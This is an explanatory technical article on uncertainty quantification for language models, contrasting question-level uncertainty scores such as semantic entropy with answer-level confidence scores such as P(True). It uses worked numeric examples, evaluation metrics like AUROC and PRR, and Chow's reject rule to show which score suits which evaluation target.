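# Uncertainty about a question and confidence in one answer: what evaluations of language models should score

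## How uncertainty scores for generated answers are made and tested

Uncertainty quantification for language models attaches a number to a model's output, meant to indicate how far a user can rely on it. Language models write fluent text whether or not the content is true, so the wording of an answer says little about whether it is correct. With a usable score, a system can decide when to decline to answer, pass the question to a human or look the matter up first. Researchers have proposed dozens of such scores. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46. Many of the best-known scores measure how much a model's answers differ when it is asked the same question several times.

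### From token probabilities to answers

Given the text so far, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. An answer is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question and the earlier tokens. This product is usually written p(y|x), where x is the question and y is the answer. These probabilities add up to 1 over all possible answers, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers for each question.

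A high p(y|x) means that an answer is typical of the text the model learned from, but the answer may still be wrong. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the objective that trains a model to predict text contains no term for whether a statement is true. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the probabilities are useful for identifying errors.

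Generating an answer from the distribution requires a rule for choosing tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same answer every time, but it can miss the most probable whole answer. For example, if the most probable first token has probability 0.40 and its best continuation has probability 0.50, greedy decoding produces an answer with probability 0.20. Another answer might start with a token of probability 0.35 and continue with probability 0.90, for a total of about 0.32.

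Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Aboulalaâ pictures a segment of length 1 cut into one piece per token, each as long as the token's probability. A dart thrown at the segment picks the token. Temperature changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw. A low temperature lengthens the long pieces and shrinks the short ones, so the draws approach greedy decoding, while a high temperature makes the pieces more equal. Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens before drawing.

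Suppose a small model receives the question "What is the capital of Australia?" (the numbers here are invented). For the first token, it assigns a probability of 0.36 to "Canberra", 0.30 to "It", 0.18 to "Sydney", 0.10 to "The" and 0.06 to "Melbourne". After "Canberra", it assigns 0.90 to the marker that ends an answer. Greedy decoding returns "Canberra", whose probability is 0.36 × 0.90 = 0.324.

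The product of many probabilities soon becomes tiny, so in practice people add their logarithms instead. The log-probability of "Canberra" is ln 0.36 + ln 0.90 = −1.02 − 0.11 = −1.13. For "It's Canberra", with token probabilities of 0.30, 0.95, 0.65 and 0.90, the sum is −1.79. The second answer means the same thing but scores lower, largely because its score also includes the probability of choosing that phrasing. Some methods offset this with length normalisation, which divides the sum by the number of tokens. Here that reverses the order, giving −0.56 per token for "Canberra" and −0.45 for "It's Canberra". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use length normalisation but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

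### From ten answers to one score

Ten draws from the model might come out like this:

| Wording | Times drawn | p(y\|x) | −ln p(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 0.324 | 1.13 |
| It's Canberra | 2 | 0.167 | 1.79 |
| The capital is Canberra | 1 | 0.050 | 3.00 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.162 | 1.82 |
| It's Sydney | 1 | 0.064 | 2.75 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.054 | 2.92 |

The oldest way to turn such a distribution into one number is its entropy, −Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x), called predictive entropy in this field. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so the standard estimate is the average of −ln p(y|x) over the answers drawn, which is 1.93 nats for the ten draws above.

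Much of that figure reflects phrasing. Six of the ten answers name Canberra, in three different wordings, and predictive entropy counts each wording as a different answer. To correct for this, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. It is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same, and taking the entropy over the groups. In their example, three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If these are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94 nats with or without grouping. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", grouping lowers it to 0.33.

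Grouping the answers requires a second model, a classifier trained to judge whether one statement entails another. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The classifier checks both directions, with the question placed before each answer because "Canberra" is not a claim on its own. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand, their classifier was right on 92.7% for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on 95.5% for CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. The classifier's mistakes directly affect the uncertainty score. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service where some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The procedure put these in separate groups, so the model appeared uncertain even though its answers differed only in how specific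 they were.

In the Australian example, grouping leaves Canberra with six answers, Sydney with three and Melbourne with one. The simplest calculation, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, uses each group's share of the samples as its probability:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

With ten samples, the entropy ranges from 0, when all ten agree, to ln 10 = 2.30, when no two do. The discrete version needs only the text of the answers, so it works on commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden. Where the probabilities are available, one can instead add up those of the distinct wordings in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. In this example, the groups get 0.66, 0.28 and 0.07, and the entropy is 0.81 nats. This figure and the discrete one estimate the same quantity, and the gap between them suggests how rough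 an estimate from ten samples is.

This kind of score is assigned to the question, so papers write it U(x). It also misses wrong answers that the model gives consistently. If the model had wrongly answered "Sydney" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random draw, and not consistent errors that a model has learned.

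### The usual test

Researchers test an uncertainty score by checking whether high uncertainty goes with mistakes on a set of questions with known answers. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) describe this as the current standard for comparing methods in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*.

1. Sample several answers from the model, often ten. These are the reference samples.
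2. Compute the uncertainty score from them. For the Australian question, that is 0.90.
3. Have the model produce one more answer, the scored answer. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, use greedy decoding for it, which here gives "Canberra".
4. Compare the scored answer with the one supplied by the dataset, and label it right or wrong.

A test of several hundred or several thousand questions produces a list of pairs, each with one score and one label. Three figures are commonly used to summarize the list.

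AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as one half. It is 1 if every correct answer has a lower score than every incorrect one, and 0.5 on average if scores are assigned at random.

AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, measures the accuracy of the answers that remain when the system refuses the most uncertain ones, averaged over all refusal rates from none to nearly all.

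The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) is the area an uncertainty score gains over random refusal, divided by the area gained by an oracle that always refuses the worst answers first. It is 1 for a score as good as the oracle, 0 for a random score, and negative for a score that tends to refuse the better answers.

Five questions are enough to see all three at work:

| Question | Reference samples by meaning | Semantic entropy | Scored answer |
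|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.00 | right |
| B | 9, 1 | 0.33 | right |
| C | 6, 4 | 0.67 | wrong |
| Australia | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | right |
| D | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.61 | wrong |

Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The right answer has the lower entropy in every pair except Australia against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The accuracy-rejection curve shows the accuracy on the remaining questions as the most uncertain are removed one at a time. Here the accuracies are 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1. Their plain average, a simple stand-in for the area under the curve, is 0.80. An oracle would score 0.87 and random refusal 0.60, so the PRR is (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.87 − 0.60), or about 0.75.

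AUROC requires a yes-or-no label, whereas AUARC and PRR also work with graded quality, such as a mark for a translation. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, chose PRR partly for that reason, since any cut-off between good and bad output is somewhat arbitrary. AUARC is the easiest to read as a practical benefit, but it depends heavily on how good the model was to begin with. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, found that a random uncertainty score on TriviaQA answers from gpt-3.5-turbo has an AUARC of 87%, while a perfect one on answers from the much weaker OPT model gets only 61%. PRR corrects for this through its two baselines, but its values can be hard to compare across papers because they are computed over different ranges. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) stops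 at 75% of answers refused, *ReDAct* (2026) stops at 50%, and Agnimo and colleagues use the full range.

On real data, AUROC values are well short of perfect. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues found an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Simply counting the groups also does fairly well. On TriviaQA, ten samples from the largest OPT model that Kuhn and colleagues tested contained an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model answered the question wrongly and 1.89 when it answered correctly. The count alone reached an AUROC of 0.79 on this test, and semantic entropy reached 0.83.

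### Where the labels come from

All of these figures depend on step 4, where each answer is labelled correct or incorrect. This is easy for a question about a capital city, but free-text answers rarely match the dataset's wording exactly. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of the longest sequence of words it shares with the dataset's answer, was above 0.3. Vashurin and colleagues note that such measures can go badly wrong when two answers differ by a single "not". Later work mostly asks another language model to judge the answer. Lin and colleagues checked such judgements against human ones and found them right about 95% of the time.

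Random labelling mistakes pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5. According to a formula from Ielanskyi and colleagues, if right and wrong answers are equally common and a fraction p of the labels is flipped at random, an AUROC of A becomes A(1 − 2p) + p. A true AUROC of 0.80 is therefore measured as 0.74 when one label in ten is wrong. Systematic mistakes are worse, because they can favour one method over another. Ielanskyi and colleagues also measured how much a researcher could improve a favoured method's ranking by choosing the labelling rule. Perplexity, a score based on the length-normalised log-probability, was among the three best methods on 12.5% of their question-answering datasets when they averaged over several judge models, and on 44.4% when they used the rule most favourable to it for each dataset.

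Better labelling does not change the structure of the test. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' formula, the uncertainty term contains the question and the model, and the correctness term contains a generated answer. Agnimo and colleagues likewise define uncertainty as a property of the question but compare each score with the quality of the observed response. In the Australian example, the score of 0.90 came from the ten reference samples, and the label "right" came from an eleventh answer. If that answer had been "Sydney", the label would have been "wrong" and the score would still have been 0.90.

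## Uncertainty about a question and confidence in one answer

Semantic entropy scores a question, so judging one particular answer requires a different kind of score. Lin and colleagues call the first kind uncertainty, U(x), and the second confidence, C(x, y). Uncertainty measures how widely the model's predicted answers spread, so it depends on the question x but not on any particular answer. Confidence also depends on a particular answer y, so two answers to the same question can have different values. Both scores also depend on the model, which the notation omits.

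One simple confidence measure C(x, y) is the share of sampled answers that mean the same as y. In the Australian example, the question has a single semantic entropy, but each answer has its own confidence: 0.6 for "Canberra", 0.3 for "Sydney" and 0.1 for "Melbourne".

### The Gaussian illustration

Lin and colleagues explain the difference with a model that predicts a number. Its predictions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance σ² measures uncertainty. To measure confidence in a particular value y, they suggest the negative z-score, −|y − μ|/σ, which is the distance from y to the mean in standard deviations, with a minus sign so that values nearer the mean score higher.

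Suppose the model estimates the length of a bridge, with a mean of 500 metres and a standard deviation of 20. The variance is 400 whatever the model answers, but the confidence is 0 for an answer of 500 metres, −0.5 for 510 and −3 for 560. For a second bridge, the mean is also 500 but the standard deviation is 2. The variance is only 4, yet an answer of 510 metres has a confidence of −5, so a question with very low uncertainty can still have answers that deserve very little confidence.

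The z-score works better as an illustration than as a practical score. It can rank answers to one question but is a poor guide across questions, because an answer exactly at the mean gets 0 however wide the curve is. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) repeats the illustration without the absolute value, so its formula would give 440 metres a confidence of +3 and 560 metres −3, although both are equally far from the mean.

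For generated text, Lin and colleagues use the entropy of the answers as the basic uncertainty score, U(x), and the probability of the answer, p(y|x), as the basic confidence score, C(x, y). Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, define confidence more strictly, as a score from 0 to 1 that should approximate the probability that the answer is correct. Such a score can be checked for calibration, for example by testing whether about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. They define uncertainty as any score that depends only on the model's distribution over answers. It need not lie between 0 and 1, and it is not the probability that the chosen answer is correct. The looser definition of confidence from Lin and colleagues is enough for AUROC, which uses only the order of the scores.

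Lin and colleagues drew the distinction partly to criticize how Kuhn and colleagues, and before them Malinin and Gales, had used U(x) to predict whether a particular response was correct. Lin and colleagues call this use problematic, and in their experiments confidence predicted the correctness of a single response more reliably than U(x) did. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, make the same objection. They call semantic entropy "prompt-wise" because it gives one value per prompt, and argue that different responses to the same prompt need "response-wise" values. These objections apply when a researcher pairs semantic entropy with the correctness label of one response, and they don't make it a bad measure of spread.

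### P(IK) and P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had already studied one score of each kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a specific sampled answer being correct, so it is an example of C(x, y). P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability the model assigns to answering a given question correctly when sampling at temperature 1. It is the same kind of score as U(x) but with the opposite sign, because a high value means the model expects to answer correctly.

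To obtain P(True), an evaluator first prompts the model to answer the question. In a second prompt, the evaluator repeats the question, presents the model's answer as a proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) divide this by the total probability of the two options, so that probability assigned to other tokens doesn't affect the score. If the model assigns 0.54 to "(A)" and 0.06 to "(B)", the score is 0.90.

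When Kadavath and colleagues put no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically lay near 50%. Adding examples mainly improved the calibration. They also showed the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them. In one example, the question was who was the third president of the United States, and the model had to judge the answer James Monroe after seeing the samples James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. Showing the samples helped on tasks with short answers, but less on programming and mathematics problems with long ones. The score is still specific to one answer, because asking about Jefferson after the same five samples can produce a different value.

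P(IK) requires training. For each training question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and marked them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model, with an extra output called a value head, to predict the label from the question alone. This prediction is P(IK), and its ideal value for that question is 20/30, or 0.67. A question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 received a P(IK) of 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when the researchers placed a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. This is consistent with a question-level score, since the article is part of the input x.

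The target of this training is the expected accuracy, which is the fraction of sampled answers that are correct. Kadavath and colleagues call it the ground-truth P(IK). It is 0.6 for the Australian question. If Sydney were the capital, the same ten samples would have an expected accuracy of 0.3, but their semantic entropy would still be 0.90. Both are properties of the question and the model, but only expected accuracy depends on which answer is true.

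Even a perfectly accurate P(IK) can mislead us about what a model knows. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, because most numbers in that range are composite, so a high P(IK) would not show that the model knew which numbers are composite.

They also checked whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is in general. They trained P(IK) on two models of the same size that had learned from different data. On questions that only model A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's average was higher on the questions that only it answered correctly, as expected if P(IK) partly reflects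 what that model knows. The gaps are small, though, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of the score.

Kadavath and colleagues gave each score its own kind of label, which the usual test does not do. They compared P(True) with whether the sample it referred to was correct, and P(IK) with whether more than half of the 30 samples were correct. On TriviaQA, their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 for P(IK).

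### Hard cases

The number of variables in a score's formula does not always show whether it measures uncertainty about a question or confidence in one answer. For a given model, the question x determines the greedy answer ŷ(x), so C(x, ŷ(x)) is formally a function of x alone. Hu and colleagues describe scoring the greedy answer as a common practical choice, because the system acts on the answer it produces and nobody can check every possible answer.

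Recomputing a score for a different answer to the same question, with the same model, shows whether the score measures confidence in one answer or uncertainty about the question. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" lowers the share of agreeing samples from 0.6 to 0.3 but leaves the semantic entropy at 0.90. The share is therefore answer-specific, even if a system only computes it for greedy answers. A test that uses only greedy answers cannot show this difference directly, because it gives only one value of each score per question.

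The probability of the most likely answer is harder to place. Matta and colleagues define confidence as the probability a model's beliefs give to an answer being right, and "prompt-level confidence" as the highest such value among all answers to the question. Aichberger and colleagues arrive at a closely related quantity from the theory of scoring rules. A scoring rule sets a penalty for a predicted distribution once an outcome is known. Averaging the penalty over the answers the model might give produces a measure of uncertainty:

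- If the penalty is −ln p(y|x), the average is the entropy.
- If the penalty is 0 when y is the most likely answer y* and 1 otherwise, the average is 1 − p(y*|x).

By this derivation, 1 − p(y*|x) summarises the distribution, as entropy does. It is also one minus the model's probability for a specific answer, y*. The second description may not apply to the returned answer when the system samples. If it draws "Sydney", the largest group still has a share of 0.6, but the share that agrees with "Sydney" is 0.3.

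Finding the most likely answer takes a lot of computation, so Aichberger and colleagues propose G-NLL, the negative log-probability of the greedy answer. In the earlier example where greedy decoding missed a more probable answer, G-NLL is 1.61, while the negative log-probability of the more probable answer is 1.16. G-NLL measures the greedy answer's negative log-probability exactly but only approximates the uncertainty about the question.

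Averaging turns any C(x, y) into a U(x). Lin and colleagues did this with P(True), taking its mean over all sampled responses to get one value per question. They also built a matched pair of scores from the similarity between samples. The confidence in a response is its average similarity to all the samples, and the uncertainty is one minus the mean of those confidences. If the similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the mean confidence for the Australian question is

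(6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.46,

and the uncertainty is 0.54. Averaging −ln C over the same ten samples gives 0.90, the discrete semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is thus itself an average of answer-specific values. The average does not preserve which answer had which value, so nobody can recover the 0.3 for "Sydney" from the 0.90.

When C(x, y) is the share of samples that give answer y, it is the probability of y under the model's answer distribution, and the shares sum to 1. This need not hold for P(True) or for a confidence the model states as a number. Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 short factual questions from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking and added up the confidences in the different answers. If only one answer can be right, the confidences should sum to 1. The sum was off by 4.13 on average for P(True) and by 5.06 for stated confidence. Since a sum of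 positive numbers can fall short of 1 by at most 1, errors this large mean the model was often nearly certain of several incompatible answers. Even shares of samples measure a model's beliefs only if the model gives each answer as often as it believes that answer to be right, an assumption that Matta and colleagues say is usually left unstated.

### Common scores by kind

The table shows common scores after the substitution. Its last column gives the values for "Canberra" and "Sydney" where the invented example has enough information to calculate them.

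| Score | What it measures | Kind | "Canberra" / "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | Average of −ln p(y\|x) over the samples | U(x) | 1.93 / 1.93 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread over groups of answers with the same meaning | U(x) | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Number of semantic sets | How many different meanings occur | U(x) | 3 / 3 |
| EigV | A graded count of meanings, from pairwise similarities | U(x) | 3 / 3 |
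| Average dissimilarity | One minus the mean similarity between samples | U(x) | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Prompt-level confidence | Confidence in the most likely answer, here the largest group's share | U(x) | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| P(IK) | Predicted share of correct answers | U(x) | one value for both |
| Negative log-probability | −ln p(y\|x) for one answer | C(x, y) | 1.13 / 1.82 |
| Negative log-probability per token | The same, divided by length; its exponential is perplexity | C(x, y) | 0.56 / 0.91 |
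| Sample agreement | Share of samples that mean the same as the answer | C(x, y) | 0.6 / 0.3 |
| Semantic density | Closeness of the samples to the answer, weighted by their probability | C(x, y) | 0.66 / 0.28 |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" when the model judges the answer | C(x, y) | a value for each |
| Verbal confidence | The probability of being right that the model states | C(x, y) | a value for each |

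Whether a high score is a good or bad sign is separate from whether the score measures uncertainty about a question or confidence in one answer. A high negative log-probability is a bad sign, and a high P(IK) is a good one. The figures for semantic density, the score that Qiu and Miikkulainen proposed, are calculated without length normalisation and with different cities treated as contradictory.

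Scores with the same name can also differ in kind. Huang and colleagues and Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*) both describe a score called repetition and attribute it to the same 2023 work. Huang and colleagues define it as the share of samples identical to the greedy answer, which makes it a confidence in that answer. Xia and colleagues define it as the share of samples that match the most frequent answer, which makes it a property of the question. The two definitions give the same score whenever the greedy answer is also the most frequent one.

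### The dispute over terms

Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty and confidence are two things or opposite ends of one thing. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) report that some researchers separate them but many treat uncertainty and lack of confidence as mostly interchangeable, and they follow the second usage for simplicity. Qiu and Miikkulainen describe the same split and write "uncertainty/confidence" when discussing other researchers' metrics.

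Huang and colleagues argue that high confidence in one answer does not imply low uncertainty about the question, because uncertainty also depends on the probabilities of the other answers. Suppose the leading answer has probability 0.6. The entropy is 0.67 nats if one other answer has the remaining 0.4, but 1.23 nats if four other answers have 0.1 each. Later in the same survey, however, Huang and colleagues use the name "predictive entropy" for −ln p(y|x), which scores a single answer.

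Xia and colleagues take a position in between and distinguish two sorts of confidence. Overall confidence is the complement of uncertainty, such as the precision 1/σ² in the Gaussian example, and each response also has its own confidence. With this usage, a reader can't tell from the word "confidence" alone which quantity is meant.

Papers that propose new methods vary just as much in how they use the two terms. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts the distinction and illustrates it with the capital of France. Uncertainty concerns the distribution over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and so on, whereas the probability of "Paris" is a confidence. The paper still treats the two as antonyms in practice, because nobody can list every possible response. *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) equates high confidence with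 low entropy and writes its confidence score as Conf(x), which has no term for the answer. *CoT-UQ* (2025) does the reverse and applies "uncertainty" to a response-wise score. *Confidence over Time* (2026) reserves "confidence" for the reliability of one generated response. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues still described the two concepts as often conflated.

Treating uncertainty about a question and confidence in one answer as opposites is harmless in some settings. If a question has only two possible answers and the system always returns the more probable one, entropy falls steadily as the probability of that answer rises from 0.5 to 1. Ranking questions from lowest to highest entropy then gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest confidence. The rankings can differ if there is a third possible answer or if the system samples the less probable of two.

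The same discussions often use an older division of uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the task, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Shorinwa and colleagues give tomorrow's temperature as an example of the first and the seventh decimal of √2, which GPT-4o mini got wrong, as an example of the second. Lin and colleagues include both sources in U(x), so separating them would still not give a confidence in a particular answer.

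### Uncertainty and risk in the 2025 formalisation

The distinction was well established by the time Ielanskyi and colleagues wrote down the standard test as a formula in 2025. They write uncertainty as u(x, w), where w stands for the model's parameters, and risk as r(x, y′), where y′ is the answer the model generated. With the settings of the estimation method left out, the result of a test on N questions is

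ξ = Cor[ u(xᵢ, w), r(xᵢ, y′ᵢ) ], for i = 1, …, N.

Cor measures how well two rankings agree, and is usually AUROC. In question answering, r is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Ielanskyi and colleagues motivate the formula by asking how risky it is to make a prediction for the input x with this model. That question is about x, but r also depends on which answer the model happened to produce.

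Several of the methods they compare do not fit the left side of the formula as written. Perplexity, P(True), G-NLL and the lowest token log-probability in an answer all require a particular answer. With greedy decoding, one can still write them as functions of x and w, for the reason given above, but with a sampled answer the score must also include y′. Their comparison therefore includes both question-level and answer-specific scores, and for question answering they judge both by whether one answer is correct.

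Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend two other tests that avoid the mismatch. One checks whether uncertainty is higher for inputs from a different source than the training data, and the other checks whether it is higher for deliberately altered inputs. In both tests, the label depends only on the input, as u(x, w) does.

One way to make the sides match for question answering is to average r over the answers the model might give, which yields one minus the expected accuracy, or 0.4 for the Australian question. The other is to keep the label for the single answer and replace u(x, w) with a confidence C(x, y′).

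## Which score is best for which target

The best score for a test depends on which answer the test labels right or wrong. For a system that returns its most probable answer, the solution comes from earlier work on pattern recognition, where a program that classifies images or characters can reject a doubtful case and leave it to a person.

### Chow's rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best way to trade errors against rejections. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states the rule compactly. The program computes the probability of each class given the input and picks the most probable class, but rejects the input if that class's probability is below a threshold t.

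The threshold t depends on the penalties. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.3 for a refusal and 0 for a right answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an average penalty of 1 − p, which is less than 0.3 only if p is above 0.7, so t is 0.7. The calculation uses no other probability, but it assumes that every wrong answer has the same penalty.

The rule also works when the number of refusals is fixed in advance. If a system must answer 100 of 200 questions, its expected number of errors is the sum of 1 − p over the questions it answers, which is smallest when it answers the 100 with the highest p. Ranking answers by p also gives the highest AUROC, because putting the answer that is more likely to be right first can only raise the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one.

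Suppose the leading answer to a question has probability 0.55. The entropy is 0.69 nats if one other answer has the remaining 0.45, 1.68 nats if nine others share it equally, and 2.40 nats if 45 others do. The leading answer is right 55% of the time in all three cases, so Chow's rule treats them alike.

### Two questions that change places

A model gives two possible answers to question A a probability of 0.5 each. For question B, it gives one answer 0.55 and nine others 0.05 each. We assume each answer is correct with the probability the model gives it. The entropy is 0.693 nats for A and 1.677 for B, so A looks much safer.

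If the test labels the most likely answer as right or wrong, B is safer, because its most likely answer has a 0.55 probability of being right, compared with 0.50 for A. Entropy wrongly ranks A as safer. On a large test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, ranking by the top probability would give an AUROC of 0.525, while ranking by entropy would give 0.475, which is worse than chance.

Now suppose the test labels one answer drawn at random. The model draws answer y with probability p(y|x), and y is then right with probability p(y|x). The chance of both is p(y|x)², and adding this up over all answers gives the chance that the sample is right:

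- A: 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50
- B: 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325

A is now safer, and entropy gives the right order, with an AUROC of 0.59 on the same mixture of questions, compared with 0.41 for the top probability. Only the answer that receives the label has changed, since the model is also the same.

Lin and colleagues' similarity method, discussed earlier, gives the Australian question an uncertainty of 0.54. This is one minus the sum of squares, or 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).

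Entropy does not always agree with the sum of squares. Three equally likely answers have an entropy of 1.10 nats, and a random sample is right 33% of the time. If one answer has probability 0.6 and eight others have 0.05 each, the entropy is higher, at 1.50 nats, yet a random sample is right 38% of the time. Entropy is therefore an approximate guide to the accuracy of a random sample, though often a good one.

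The sum of squares gives the best ranking only among scores that ignore which answer the model drew. Once the answer is known, Chow's argument applies to it directly, and the best score is p(y|x). Suppose a system has one sampled answer for each of 100 questions like A and 100 like B, and must answer 155 of them. If it ranks by the sum of squares, it answers all the A questions and 55 arbitrary B questions, and gets about 68 right. If it ranks by p(y|x), it answers the A questions and the roughly 55 B questions where it drew the leading answer, and gets about 80 right.

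### When the choice makes no difference

With only two possible answers, entropy, top probability and the sum of squared probabilities always give the same ranking. If the more likely answer has probability p, the slope of the entropy is ln((1 − p)/p), which is negative whenever p is above 0.5, so entropy falls as p rises. The sum of squares, 1 − 2p(1 − p), rises with p over the same range.

Top probability and entropy can rank questions differently once a third answer is possible. Probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 have a higher top value than 0.5 and 0.5, but also a higher entropy (1.03 against 0.69). Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, note that the differences may be minimal when a model splits its probability among only a few classes, as on the image dataset CIFAR-10. A test made up of such questions cannot show which score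 is better.

Hellman and Raviv give another reason why entropy often does well even when the test labels the most likely answer. They prove that the chance of that answer being wrong is at most half the entropy in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats). If the probabilities are correct, an entropy of 0.2 bits therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 10%. For question A, the entropy is 1 bit, and the error rate equals the limit of 0.5. For question B, the entropy is 2.42 bits, and the limit of 1.21 is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Low entropy is good evidence that the leading answer is right, but high entropy is weak evidence that it is wrong.

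### Entropy and G-NLL from scoring rules

Aichberger and colleagues derive both entropy and the top probability from proper scoring rules. A scoring rule sets a penalty for a predicted distribution. It is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by announcing the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if announcing any other distribution would raise the expected penalty.

Aichberger and colleagues start with the average penalty that other plausible models, those consistent with the training data, would receive for answers drawn from the model in use. They split this average into the penalty the model in use receives for its own answers and the extra penalty from disagreement between the models. They keep only the first part because nobody can average over every plausible version of a model with billions of parameters.

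That part is the entropy under the logarithmic score, −ln p(y|x). Under the zero-one score, which penalises every answer except the most likely one, y*, it is 1 − p(y*|x).

Aichberger and colleagues then replace 1 − p(y*|x) with −ln p(y*|x). Both fall as p(y*|x) rises, so the ranking stays the same. The new quantity, called min-entropy, is never larger than the ordinary entropy. For question A it is 0.693, equal to the entropy, while for question B it is only 0.598.

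Since finding y* is too costly, the last step takes the most probable token at each position instead:

G-NLL = −Σₜ ln max p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the maximum is over the possible tokens yₜ at position t, and the earlier tokens are those greedy decoding has already chosen.

Hofman and colleagues consider a third rule, the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Its average penalty is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

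| Scoring rule | Average penalty | Question A | Question B | What it ranks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −Σ p ln p | 0.693 | 1.677 | The log-probability that the model gives to the right answer |
| Brier | 1 − Σ p² | 0.50 | 0.675 | Whether a random sample is right |
| Zero-one | 1 − max p | 0.50 | 0.45 | Whether the most likely answer is right |

All three rules are proper, so the choice between them has to depend on the task. (The zero-one score is not strictly proper, since it gives the same penalty to any forecast with the same leading answer.) Hofman and colleagues prove that if a system refuses its most doubtful cases first, ranking cases by their expected loss minimizes the expected average loss over all refusal rates. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) calls the rule used to build the score the uncertainty loss and the rule used to judge the results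 the task loss. The two should match.

Hofman and colleagues tested this with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on CoverType, a dataset of forest types. Matching the score to the task loss worked best, most clearly when the task loss was zero-one. For the separate task of recognising images from outside the training data, a measure derived from the logarithmic score did best. With an ensemble of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images from CIFAR-100, this measure had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.852 for the Brier version and 0.762 for the zero-one version.

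The usual test of language models labels the greedy answer right or wrong, so the task loss is zero-one. Semantic entropy comes from the logarithmic score, so it would not give the best ranking for that test even if every probability were perfect.

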